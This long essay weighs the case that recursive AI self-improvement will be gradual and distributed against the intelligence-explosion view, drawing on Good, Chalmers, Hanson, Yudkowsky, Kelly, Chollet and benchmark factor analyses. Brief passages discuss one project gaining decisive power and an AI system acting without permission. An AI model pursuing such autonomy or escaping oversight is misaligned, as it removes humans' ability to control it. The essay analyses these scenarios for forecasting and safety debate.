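# The case that AI self-improvement will be gradual and distributed

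## What the gradual view claims

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help more with the systems that follow. People who hold the gradual view expect this process to continue, perhaps very quickly, but in steps that build on one another and with several developers advancing at about the same time. Progress can be fast and still count as "gradual" in this debate, as long as it has no discontinuities, which are sudden jumps worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. Many other people expect the process to end in an intelligence explosion, in which each round of improvement speeds up the next and capability rises far above its earlier trend.

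### Good's argument and what it needs

The statistician Irving John Good made the classic argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine would design better machines than people can, those machines would do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". A few years earlier, Good (1962) had proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, scaling it up to that of a human baby, educating it, teaching it its own construction and asking it to design a larger and more economical machine, and had predicted an explosive development in science.

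Good left most of his premises unstated. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), spells them out. It starts from a first machine more intelligent than any human and calls the gap between that machine and its designer δ. The central step is that every machine in the sequence can build a successor smarter than itself by at least δ. If δ is a ratio, enough repetitions lead to a system as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse. The argument also requires that people build the first machine, that intelligence can be compared across very different systems, and that nothing, such as a war or a decision to leave the research alone, stops the machines from using their abilities.

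The premise Chalmers considers most crucial is his proportionality thesis, the claim that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He sees several ways it could fail. There may be an upper limit to intelligence, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. Returns may also diminish, so that a 10 per cent gain in one generation yields 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. In that case, improvement would continue indefinitely, but the total gain would level off at about 21 per cent.

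Two further premises concern time. Good's reasoning implies a sequence of better machines, but not how quickly they will follow one another. To get a rapid sequence, Chalmers also assumes that the machines will run on hardware much faster than the brain. The second premise is that the growth will last. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, points out that many quantities accelerate for a while and then level off. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model predicted it would reach infinity by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

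Chalmers shows that Good's argument does not need general intelligence. It is enough that systems with more of some single capacity, such as programming ability, are proportionately better at building systems with more of it, and that this capacity goes along with others that people care about. To refute Good, someone who denies that intelligence is one thing must also show that no narrower skill can drive this kind of self-improvement, or that any skill that can brings little else with it.

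### Weak and strong recursion

Writers use "recursive self-improvement" in a wide sense and a narrow one, and switching between them causes much confusion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper from the research organisation Forethought, uses the wide sense, which covers everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and includes loops whose gains soon fade. Researchers have already used AI to find faster ways of multiplying matrices, a basic operation in neural networks, and to write code for new AI systems, so by this standard the process is well under way. In the narrow sense, the term applies only when AI systems make their successors with no human involvement.

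Dean Ball drew a similar line in November 2026 in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. Weak recursion, as he defines it, occurs when a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron to make iron, and railways carried the materials for further railways. Strong recursion occurs when a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor autonomously, which as far as anyone knows has never happened. Humans do not manage it either: each generation adds to the stock of knowledge that the next inherits, but parents do not design their children's brains. (The phrase has an older life. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who will come up again below, called one of his posts of 2008 "Sustained Strong Recursion".)

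Ball sees ample evidence of weak recursion at the leading AI companies and almost none of strong recursion. He bases this partly on a study of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR found faster progress on well-specified tasks, and Ball's guess, a reasonable one, is that people still do most of the specifying. Ball works at OpenAI, which would have much to lose from restrictions on using AI in AI research. He argues against such restrictions in the same post, though he says his views are his own.

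Ball's distinction is useful for showing what has not happened yet, but less useful for predicting speed. A company where AI systems did 95% of the research while people chose the goals would still count as weak recursion, and he accepts that weak recursion could raise capabilities over the coming year or so faster than anything seen so far. Continued human involvement is therefore not enough to support the gradual view. Its proponents need to explain why self-improvement would not accelerate out of control even as the human share of the work shrinks.

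### Speed, jumps and leads

Arguments about an AI "takeoff" often combine three questions: how fast capability rises, whether it rises in jumps, and whether one developer gets far ahead of the rest.

Growth can be very fast without any sudden jumps. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18, yet the curve is smooth all the way up to that limit. The usual vocabulary makes this easy to miss, because a takeoff described as "slow" can still be fast. The textbook of CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, cites the researcher Paul Christiano's description of a "slow takeoff" as like the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster.

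According to Scott Alexander's newsletter Astral Codex Ten, the researcher Tom Davidson used a model of AI progress to forecast that AI systems would take three years to go from being able to do a fifth of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Within another year they would be well beyond human ability. If progress over the three years were even, the share of jobs would rise by a little over two percentage points a month. No month need look like a break with the one before, and several companies might be making this progress together, but the whole change would still take only three years. Alexander compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is dangerously steep even though each point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away.

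Something like this may already have happened in mathematics. The economist Noah Smith writes in Noahpinion that in about three years, AI went from failing at addition to solving problems that no human mathematician had been able to solve. He adds that nobody considers this an intelligence explosion, and he doubts that one would be easy to distinguish from current progress.

Whether one developer pulls ahead is a separate question, though the answer depends partly on speed. Yudkowsky's 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* has a section on local versus distributed explosions, which implies that an explosion need not take place inside one project. But faster growth widens the gap between developers. A rival six months behind has about 71 per cent of the leader's capability if capability doubles every year, but less than 2 per cent if it doubles every month. *The Dynamics of Intelligence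 Explosions* lists this widening gap among the dangers of recursive self-improvement because it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Anyone who expects AI progress to be both fast and distributed has to explain why the delays between developers would shrink along with the doubling times.

### The argument in five steps

Different people have contributed different parts of the gradual case, and few of them would accept all of it. The combined argument is as follows.

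1. Ability has many dimensions. A system may be far ahead of people at writing code and behind them at judging which experiment is worth running, so better AI does not arrive as a single quantity going up.
2. Much of what makes an intelligent agent effective lies outside the agent, in its culture, its tools, its institutions and the other minds around it. A system that rewrites its own code leaves all of that as it was.
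3. Research meets diminishing returns and scarce inputs. Researchers pick the easy ideas first, and experiments take computing power, data and time, which extra cleverness replaces only in part.
4. Influence requires adoption. Firms and public bodies have to buy a system, learn to trust it and rearrange their work around it before its abilities change much in the world.
5. Gains leak to rivals. Staff change employers, products give away how they work, and competitors copy what succeeds, so no lead lasts long.

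Steps 1 to 3 concern capability, meaning how good the systems become and how quickly. Steps 4 and 5 concern influence, meaning what people or machines can do with that capability and how many of them share it. Leaks also raise rivals' capability, but they matter to the argument because they keep power spread out. Someone can accept one half and reject the other, for instance by expecting machines to outthink everyone in a laboratory while hospitals and ministries take decades to use them.

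Two steps of the argument, that ability has many dimensions and that much of it lies outside the system, are reasons to doubt a sudden all-round leap, but they do not limit the speed of improvement. For that, the gradual view relies mostly on diminishing returns and scarce inputs. As Noahpinion puts it, the outcome depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. If AI improves faster, the gradual view has to rely on adoption and leakage alone, and both have gaps. A developer can use its best systems for its own research without waiting for customers, and a system that acts without permission does not have to wait for anyone.

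*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) records the computer scientist Yann LeCun's premise that AI breakthroughs will leak quickly through the technology industry and so keep any single actor from gaining a lasting decisive advantage. For this to hold, breakthroughs must spread quickly relative to the self-improvement loop. If the loop is fast enough, a rival six months behind may be unable to catch up.

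Opponents of the gradual view expect that once AI systems do the research, returns on that research will stay high enough for each round to speed up the next, so that capability rises above its earlier trend within years or much less. Many add that this could happen inside a single project, which might then gain decisive power before the rest of the world had time to copy it or respond.

### A short history

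In late 2008, Yudkowsky, who works on AI theory, and the economist Robin Hanson argued the two sides in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange; "foom" is slang for very rapid self-improvement. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, in which each invention gives people a starting point for others.

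Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to secretly use a set of tools to improve those same tools until it can take over most industries. He then asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand professionals. Despite this rare head start, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. It had not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson thought this was because a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He also thought that information now leaks between competitors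 more than it once did.

Yudkowsky replied that what mattered was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output turns back into its own resources or design. He said that recursivity and cumulative advantage explained both the success of human brains and the failure of Engelbart's team. The reply has some force, because Engelbart's tools improved while the brains of the people using them, the slow part of the loop, stayed the same. Engelbart's story is good evidence about weak recursion in which humans do most of the thinking, but much poorer evidence about recursion in which they do little of it.

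Later writers added other arguments. In 2017 Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, attacked the idea that intelligence is a single dimension, and the AI researcher François Chollet argued that it depends on a body, an environment and a culture. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, brought the gradual view into AI safety research, arguing that before anyone builds a very powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse version. In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor shifted the focus from invention to adoption in their essay "AI as Normal Technology". Although these writers all support the gradual view, they disagree about a lot. Christiano expects great upheaval and takes the danger of losing control of AI seriously, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to take decades.

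By the autumn of 2026 the argument had turned to data from inside the companies. Noahpinion contrasts the writer Ramez Naam and the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who stress diminishing returns, with METR's report on Anthropic and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects AI to master AI research much as it did mathematics. New data may settle less than one would hope. Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, and found that opponents seldom disagree about present facts and differ mostly over forecasts and causes. In the study's comparison of LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks that nobody can control a superintelligence permanently, the two agree on the current state of the technology and that human extinction would be unacceptable, but disagree about how fast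 capability will arrive and whether anyone could recover from a failure. The sample is a single podcast, and what people say on air need not be their full reasoning.

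## Whether intelligence is a single quantity

The argument for an intelligence explosion treats intelligence as a single quantity, like height. Others think intelligence has many dimensions and is more like fitness, a loose name for many capacities that can rise and fall separately. If they are right, "smarter" has no fixed meaning, and it is unclear what would grow explosively.

### No ladder of minds

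Kelly (2017) made a popular version of this argument in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his site The Technium. He rejects the picture of intelligence as a ladder, with small animals on the low rungs, geniuses near the top and AI about to climb past them. He compares it to the old belief that evolution leads upwards from fish to humans. He prefers to chart evolution as a disk that branches out from the centre, with every living species on the rim, equally evolved. He points out that nobody has a measurement that could rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could, but it is dim in most other ways.

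Kelly expects AI to go the same way, with many kinds of artificial mind that are each strong in some kinds of thinking and weak in others. He calls this "a Cambrian explosion rather than a nuclear explosion", referring to the period when most of the main animal groups appeared. He argues that every engineering design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will lose to specialised minds at each job. Two centuries after the Industrial Revolution, machines as a class beat people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. He also doubts that intelligence alone would achieve much, and calls the opposite belief "thinkism". Nobody can work out how cells age just by reading all the existing research and thinking hard, because somebody has to run the experiments.

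Parts of the essay have aged badly. Kelly found "zero evidence" that machine intelligence was growing exponentially, but he wrote that before any of the language models in the studies below had been released. His claim about trade-offs also looks weaker now. A trade-off limits what a designer can do with a fixed budget, but a bigger budget can let a generalist beat an earlier specialist. This happened in language processing, where models trained only to predict the next word of web text overtook systems built for particular tasks, according to *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a post from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

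Kelly's list of possible minds includes superlogical minds without emotion, slow minds with vast memories, and one capable of "creating a greater mind that can create a yet greater mind". The last entry is awkward for Kelly because it describes Good's machine, which a great variety of possible minds does not exclude.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. It is more general the wider the range of goals and environments. Suppose someone sorted all mental tasks into types, weighted each type, measured a system on every one and combined the results into a single number. An equally reasonable scheme would give a very different number, and nothing would settle which was right. Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore reject what they call the linear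 model, in which all intelligent beings can be ranked on one line from less to more intelligent. François Chollet goes further and denies that general intelligence exists.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, with occasional mistakes that few people would make. An image classifier may recognise objects under a huge range of conditions but mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They think such a mistake shows a blind spot, much as optical illusions do in people, whereas on the linear model it would show that the system is nowhere near human level. They also argue that although a high IQ score may go along with other abilities in humans, that is no reason to think it does in a language model.

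None of this implies that progress will be slow, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel do not claim that it does. They note that the linear model concerns how minds rank, not how fast they develop. Their argument bears on the intelligence explosion because a graph of rising intelligence needs something on its vertical axis, and without a single ordering "it can't be intelligence that grows exponentially". Something else could still grow exponentially, such as the number of research problems that AI systems solve in a month, and that might be enough reason for concern.

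### An example with three systems

Suppose someone scores three AI systems from 0 to 10 on writing code, choosing experiments and explaining results, then calculates two overall scores for each. One puts most of the weight on writing code, the other on choosing experiments.

| System | Code | Choosing experiments | Explaining results | Overall, weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Overall, weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
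|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 5 | 7.0 | 4.6 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 5 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| C | 10 | 9 | 8 | 9.4 | 9.0 |

A's score of 7.0 is 0.6 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 5. With these scores, A beats B whenever code has more weight than choosing experiments and loses whenever it has less. With equal weights they tie at 5.67. Whether A is smarter than B depends on what someone wants done, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect. But C beats both under any non-negative weights, because it is ahead in every column.

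*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, makes the same point using baseball. Playing centre field takes running, throwing, hitting accurately, hitting with power and other skills. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than the post's author at all of them, so nobody has to weigh one skill against another to say who is better at the position. The author takes no view on whether machine intelligence will have one dimension or many. If it has many, he expects machines to surpass people gradually, in more and more of them.

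A commenter under the post fairly objected that people know which skills make a centre fielder but not which skills make up intelligence. If the list of abilities has no end, nobody can check that a system is ahead of people on all of them. But a system that beat people at science, engineering, strategy and persuasion would count as a superintelligence for most purposes, even if it lost to them at poetry.

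### What a self-improvement loop needs

An explosion may not even require a system like C, since a loop can run on a narrower capacity, as Chalmers showed. An AI could be hopeless with people, unable to fold a towel and still very good at machine-learning research. To rule out an explosion, the argument from many dimensions has to apply to the abilities that go into AI research itself. (Thorstad's critique does not have this problem. It concerns growth rates, and would stand even if intelligence were a single quantity.)

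AI research uses many abilities. People who build a better language model have to write and debug code, do some mathematics, come up with ideas, judge which ones are worth an expensive experiment, interpret ambiguous results and keep thousands of processors running. If the work needs all of these abilities and the weakest one sets the pace, the number of dimensions matters a great deal. System A would do research at level 3, its score for choosing experiments, and raising its coding score from 9 to 90 would not raise that level.

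This is the most favorable assumption for the gradual view, and it is probably too strong. A company could have A write the code and B choose the experiments, which would give the pair a profile of (9, 8, 5). Kelly himself expects people to combine different kinds of artificial thinking into "societies of mind". A company could also improve several abilities at once, and if its models choose experiments badly, it has a strong reason to train them to choose better.

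How hard it is for AI to improve itself depends on whether gains in one skill carry over to others. Suppose an AI system finds a better training method, and the next model writes better code because of it. If the new model also chooses better experiments, the whole self-improvement loop gets stronger. If it doesn't, someone has to create training material for choosing experiments, which is harder than creating it for code. Code passes or fails its tests within minutes, but it may take months to find out whether an experiment was a good choice.

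The Epoch AI post describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only improve models by raising that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities that each take separate work, and developers do all of that work because customers want all the abilities. AlphaGo, which was superhuman at go and could do nothing else, looked like a product of the contingent world. Early language models looked more like products of the deep one. Test scores would be roughly the same in both worlds.

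In the deep world, a better training method makes the next AI system better at every part of AI research, whereas in the contingent world someone has to pay for each percentage point of improvement on every test, and AI keeps improving across the board only as long as the funding continues. The case for gradual improvement is much stronger in the contingent world. Self-improvement could still work there, since AI systems might do much of the separate work themselves, such as writing the training tasks. But they would have to improve many abilities at once, each with its own costs, and the abilities that improved slowly would hold back the others.

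The best test would be to train a model on one research skill, such as debugging, and check whether it also got better at another, such as choosing experiments. The studies below compare finished models across many tests, which is easier.

### One large factor

The chance that a new system is better at everything depends on how closely abilities move together. Suppose a new model has a 90 per cent chance of beating its predecessor at any given ability. If there are 50 abilities and they vary independently, the chance that it beats its predecessor on all 50 is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about half of one per cent. If they always rise or fall together, the chance is 90 per cent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make their own case conditional on this, writing that a single scale throws away a huge amount of information to the extent that the correlations between dimensions are weak.

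Psychologists have measured such correlations in people for more than a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general ability, *g*, to explain this. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), the largest common dimension typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in human test scores.

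The method carries over to AI with models in place of people. Researchers rescale the scores on each test to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, then compute how strongly each pair of tests correlates. Next they find the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, called the first principal component. They remove it, find the next largest, and so on. (Factor analysis is similar but considers only the variation the tests share.) To decide how many components are real, they often run the same procedure on random numbers and keep only the components larger than chance would produce.

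Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied this to the July 2026 leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Only 96 entries had scores on all twelve tests, and some of those were the same model at different settings. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also took its scores from Artificial Analysis, so it is not really an independent check. Krakauer collected his scores from company reports and outside evaluations. *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers creative tasks in six domains, and Epoch AI's post uses a varied set of benchmarks from 2023 onwards.

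| Source | Models | Tests | Variation in the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative domains | 82% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | benchmarks from 2023 or later | about 50% |

These shares are mostly well above the human figure. Models that are good at one thing tend to be good at the rest, which is evidence against the view that AI abilities will develop separately. The lowest share comes from Epoch's tests, which are the most varied. They include videos, operating a desktop computer and playing a factory-building game, while the batteries of Zhu and Krakauer consist mostly or entirely of questions, code and office-type tasks. This suggests that narrow batteries inflate the single factor's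 share, although the comparison is rough because Epoch also had to fill in many missing scores.

Comparing AI models released years apart also raises the correlations between their benchmark scores. If someone tested children aged 5 to 15 in reading, running and arithmetic, the three scores would correlate strongly because older children are better at all three, but this would not show that reading and running draw on a common ability. Similarly, a model from 2025 will outscore GPT-2, from 2019, on almost any test. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, nearly as high across subjects (0.68) as within them (0.79), but warns that wide ranges of release dates push such figures up.

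Krakauer corrected for this by subtracting from each model's score the score expected from its release date. The first component then fell from 90 to 77 per cent of the variation, and the effective number of dimensions rose from 1.23 to 1.61. That number would be 1 if a single component captured all the variation and 5 if his five tests were uncorrelated. In Zhu's data, the same kind of correction lowered the first factor's share of the common variation from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, though the margin of error is wide enough that the true drop could be zero. Zhu also reports that when Kearns corrected for model size in an older set of open models, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

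So a large common factor remains in every case. Even models from the same month differ mostly in how good they are overall.

### What the first factor leaves out

The remaining variation is smaller and harder to interpret. A second component in Epoch's data was of borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks, meaning multi-step work with software tools, and relatively poor at vision and advanced maths. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced maths without separate effort. Epoch's post describes this as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, which seems right.

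Krakauer finds two clusters of tests under the general factor: reasoning (competition maths and graduate-level science questions) and execution (school arithmetic and short programming problems). Part of his evidence is weak. After he removes the first component, most of the remaining correlations between tests are negative, averaging −0.24. But his five tests count almost equally in that component, so the remaining scores must nearly sum to zero, which by itself would make the average correlation about −0.25.

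The scores with only the time trend removed are better evidence, because nothing forces them into a pattern. In these scores, arithmetic and programming correlate at 0.90, competition maths and science at 0.86, and arithmetic and science at only 0.47. These correlations are based on 19 models, so they are suggestive at best.

Krakauer's title also refers to a fall in the general factor, but the evidence for that is even weaker. The factor's share within each successive period fell from 92 to 80 to 64 per cent, which would fit with developers starting to specialise once reasoning models arrived in late 2024. The 64 per cent figure comes from four models, which Krakauer says are too few to confirm it. When he adds models one by one to the whole collection, the share on the same tests stays above 90 per cent.

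Zhu asked whether tests that imitate paid work measure something of their own. By the rule he had fixed in advance, they did not. All twelve tests came out as a single factor. He then predicted each work test from the other eleven tests. A plain average of those eleven explained 77 per cent of the variation, and three factors explained 81 per cent. The improvement was small but larger than expected by chance. However, it also appeared for most of the academic tests, and it vanished when he switched to a different family of prediction methods. Zhu concludes, probably correctly, that these tests measure neither one capability nor many.

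*AGC-Bench* has somewhat stronger evidence for a separate ability. All six creative domains share a common factor, which remains after controlling for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. That factor could still reflect some other general strength, such as knowledge.

Earlier studies disagreed even about the number of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes a study of 29 models that found three factors, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension accounted for a third of the shared variation. Maimon and colleagues, whom Zhu cites, found eight factors in 60 models. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts to the choice of models and tests. Factor analysis needs a varied sample of both, and psychologists took decades to assemble a suitable range of tests for humans. The number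 of factors also depends on the rule for deciding which ones to keep.

The sharpest disagreement comes from a study of individual questions. *JE-IRT* (2025) places models and questions in a shared space with many dimensions and finds the variation spread fairly evenly over a large number of them, so no single ability score is enough. Some of that spread comes from the method, since it grew with the number of dimensions used. But both results can be true. A benchmark score averages many questions, so two models can miss quite different ones and still get similar totals as their strengths and weaknesses cancel out. The general factor describes these averages well, but it may be less informative for someone with one specific task to delegate to a model.

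### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI uses the common factor to give each model a single score. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines results from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and follows the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each model gets one number for its capability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects them:

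expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Scores rise with capability along an S-shaped curve, and the benchmark's slope sets how steep the curve is. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should get 39 per cent on WeirdML and 25 per cent on ARC-AGI. At 150 it should get 59 and 72 per cent. Going from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI.

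Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone. It can therefore compare two models that were never run on the same benchmark, as long as other models and benchmarks link them. Without such links, nobody could follow progress over more than a few years, because old benchmarks can't distinguish between new models once they all score close to 100 per cent.

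The scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places everything else relative to those two. The scores therefore don't mean that GPT-5 is 15 per cent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, just as 15 degrees Celsius is not 50 per cent hotter than 10.

Kelly's question of whether machine intelligence is doubling has no answer on a scale like the ECI. Under its formula, ten extra points multiply a model's odds of success by about 8 on a steep benchmark like ARC-AGI and by about 2 on a shallower one like WeirdML. Linear growth in ECI points is therefore exponential growth in the odds of success, and which one to call "capability" is a matter of choice.

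Rankings of models are more robust than estimates of growth rates. Zhu mentions a separate price index built from benchmark scores. Removing the benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the order of the models, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but it moved the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6. The debate about an explosion depends much more on the rate of growth than on the order of the models.

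### Why a good fit does not prove a single cause

The ECI has one capability number per model because Epoch AI built it that way, an assumption Epoch calls "over-simplified". Epoch reports that a model's ECI predicts its actual scores very well, but this does not by itself show that the ECI measures a real property of the models, something like Spearman's *g*. Epoch also publishes separate scores for software engineering and maths.

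Several things could make scores rise together without a common ability behind them. Newer models usually come from larger training runs and better methods, which help with everything. Developers train on much the same internet text, so their models may know similar things. Companies also work on all the benchmarks they know their customers look at. Krakauer points out that human testing has no equivalent, since nobody breeds people to do well on IQ tests. The benchmarks are also not a fair sample of what minds can do, because people design them with current models in mind, and the ones that become widely used tend to be those where the best models do badly.

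A common factor can appear even without a general ability, simply because tests draw on overlapping sets of abilities, as Godfrey Thomson argued against Spearman in 1916. Suppose there are 100 independent abilities, and each test draws on 60 of them picked at random. Any two tests will share about 36, and their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. If a large number of models took twelve such tests, the first component would account for about 63 per cent of the variation in their scores, which is more than in human data.

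Krakauer distinguishes *g* as a summary of test scores from *g* as a cause of them. It is closer to a cause if the scores correlate because the models share a design, and closer to a summary if they correlate because the models share training text or because later models are simply better. His verdict is mixed. The contrast between reasoning and execution persists across periods, which suggests that it reflects something real about how the models work, but finer groupings change depending on which models are in the sample.

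A summary of a model's abilities is enough to predict how next year's model will do on a familiar test, but not to predict the effects of self-improvement. In self-improvement, a person or an AI system intervenes to improve one ability, and what matters is which others change with it. Data on finished models cannot show this, because their developers had already worked on many abilities at once. The Epoch post suggests finding an unusual test that no developer has prepared for and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. But outsiders do not know what the models were trained on, so they cannot be sure which tests are unusual.

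### Uneven abilities

METR found in 2025 that models' time horizons differ by a factor of more than 100 between domains. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Time horizons were among the longest for coding and reasoning, and among the shortest for operating a computer through its screen.

Large differences in performance between domains are compatible with a single factor, because factor analysis doesn't measure them. It first sets the average score on each test to zero, which removes differences in level between domains. It then measures whether the models that do better in one domain also do better in another. That can be true even if every model is good at coding and bad at using a mouse.

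The ECI formula accounts for uneven results in the same way, by assigning some tests a higher difficulty than others. With a slope of 0.15, a model at 150 should score 95 per cent on a benchmark of difficulty 130 and 5 per cent on one of difficulty 170, so a single capability number can produce results that uneven. A single number fails only when the order of difficulty differs between test-takers.

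Tasks that are hard for one AI model are mostly hard for others, but they often differ from the tasks that are hard for people. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and would do little better than guess on graduate-level science questions. For several years language models did well on the science questions and poorly on the puzzles, so no single scale can rank people and models correctly on both tests. In early 2026 Chilson and Schwitzgebel still cited everyday visual scenes and manual dexterity as things that people handle without effort and machines struggle with. AI's abilities are also uneven within research. Noah Smith noted that AI has solved mathematical problems that no human had solved, while Dean Ball guessed that people at Anthropic still do most of the work of specifying tasks.

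The philosophers and the statisticians disagree less than they seem to, because they compare different things. Kelly, writing about animals, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel, writing about strange minds, compare different kinds of mind. The factor studies compare AI models with one another, and a handful of companies make those models by similar methods from similar data. A single scale can work well for comparing such models and still fail when used to compare them with humans.

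The evidence is consistent with a new model that beats its predecessor at almost everything, like system C, but it counts against AI overtaking people at everything in the same month. The delay between domains depends on how fast AI improves. A hundredfold gap in time horizon is 6.6 doublings. The weaker domain is therefore almost four years behind if horizons in both domains double every seven months, and less than seven months behind if they double every month. Uneven ability spreads the change over years when progress is moderate, but it offers little protection against an explosion that has already begun, because very fast progress shortens the delay to months.

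Coding and mathematics are among AI's strongest abilities, and AI research relies on both, so a self-improvement loop might start while AI is still clearly worse than people at many other things. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, warns that anyone who expects AI to become humanlike before it becomes superintelligent could be caught off guard.

Uneven ability within research would support the gradual view most. If AI systems stay much worse at deciding what to investigate than at carrying out the investigation, people will remain necessary and progress will depend partly on their pace. Neither Krakauer's five core tests nor Zhu's twelve include a test of deciding what to investigate, so a high score on the general factor is poor evidence of whether a system has that skill.

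## How far intelligence depends on culture, tools and other minds

Human scientists learn to choose good experiments mostly from one another. They pick it up from supervisors, colleagues, old papers and failed projects, and a brilliant person without any of these would probably be bad at it. In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", Chollet made the best-known case that intelligence in general depends on such surroundings. Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works.)

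### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

Chollet's case against general intelligence starts from the idea that every mind is specialised for the life its owner leads, whether human or octopus. He doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, because the brain is adapted to a body with grabbing hands and eyes in a moving head. He also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance on average across all possible problems.

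Yudkowsky replies that the theorem averages over worlds that mostly contain no patterns, while the real world is full of them. He compares two rules for predicting a coin that may be biased. One always gives heads a 73 per cent chance. The other, Laplace's rule of succession, adjusts to the flips so far. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), which is 5/6 after four heads in a row. If the true chance is 73 per cent, Laplace's rule does about as well as the fixed rule after a couple of hundred flips. If it is 7 per cent, Laplace's rule still does well, while the fixed rule is useless. A person is more general still and will notice if the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, whereas Laplace's rule only estimates that a third of the flips are heads.

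Yudkowsky thinks human intelligence is general in the sense that it evolved without cars, aeroplanes or space travel, yet people learned to drive and fly, and walked on the Moon. His argument is clearly stronger than Chollet's. Chollet is still right that any mind needs some experience of a new situation before it can do well there. Yudkowsky accepts this but asks how much experience it needs. If an AI needs three days to learn to control an octopus's body, the requirement hardly matters.

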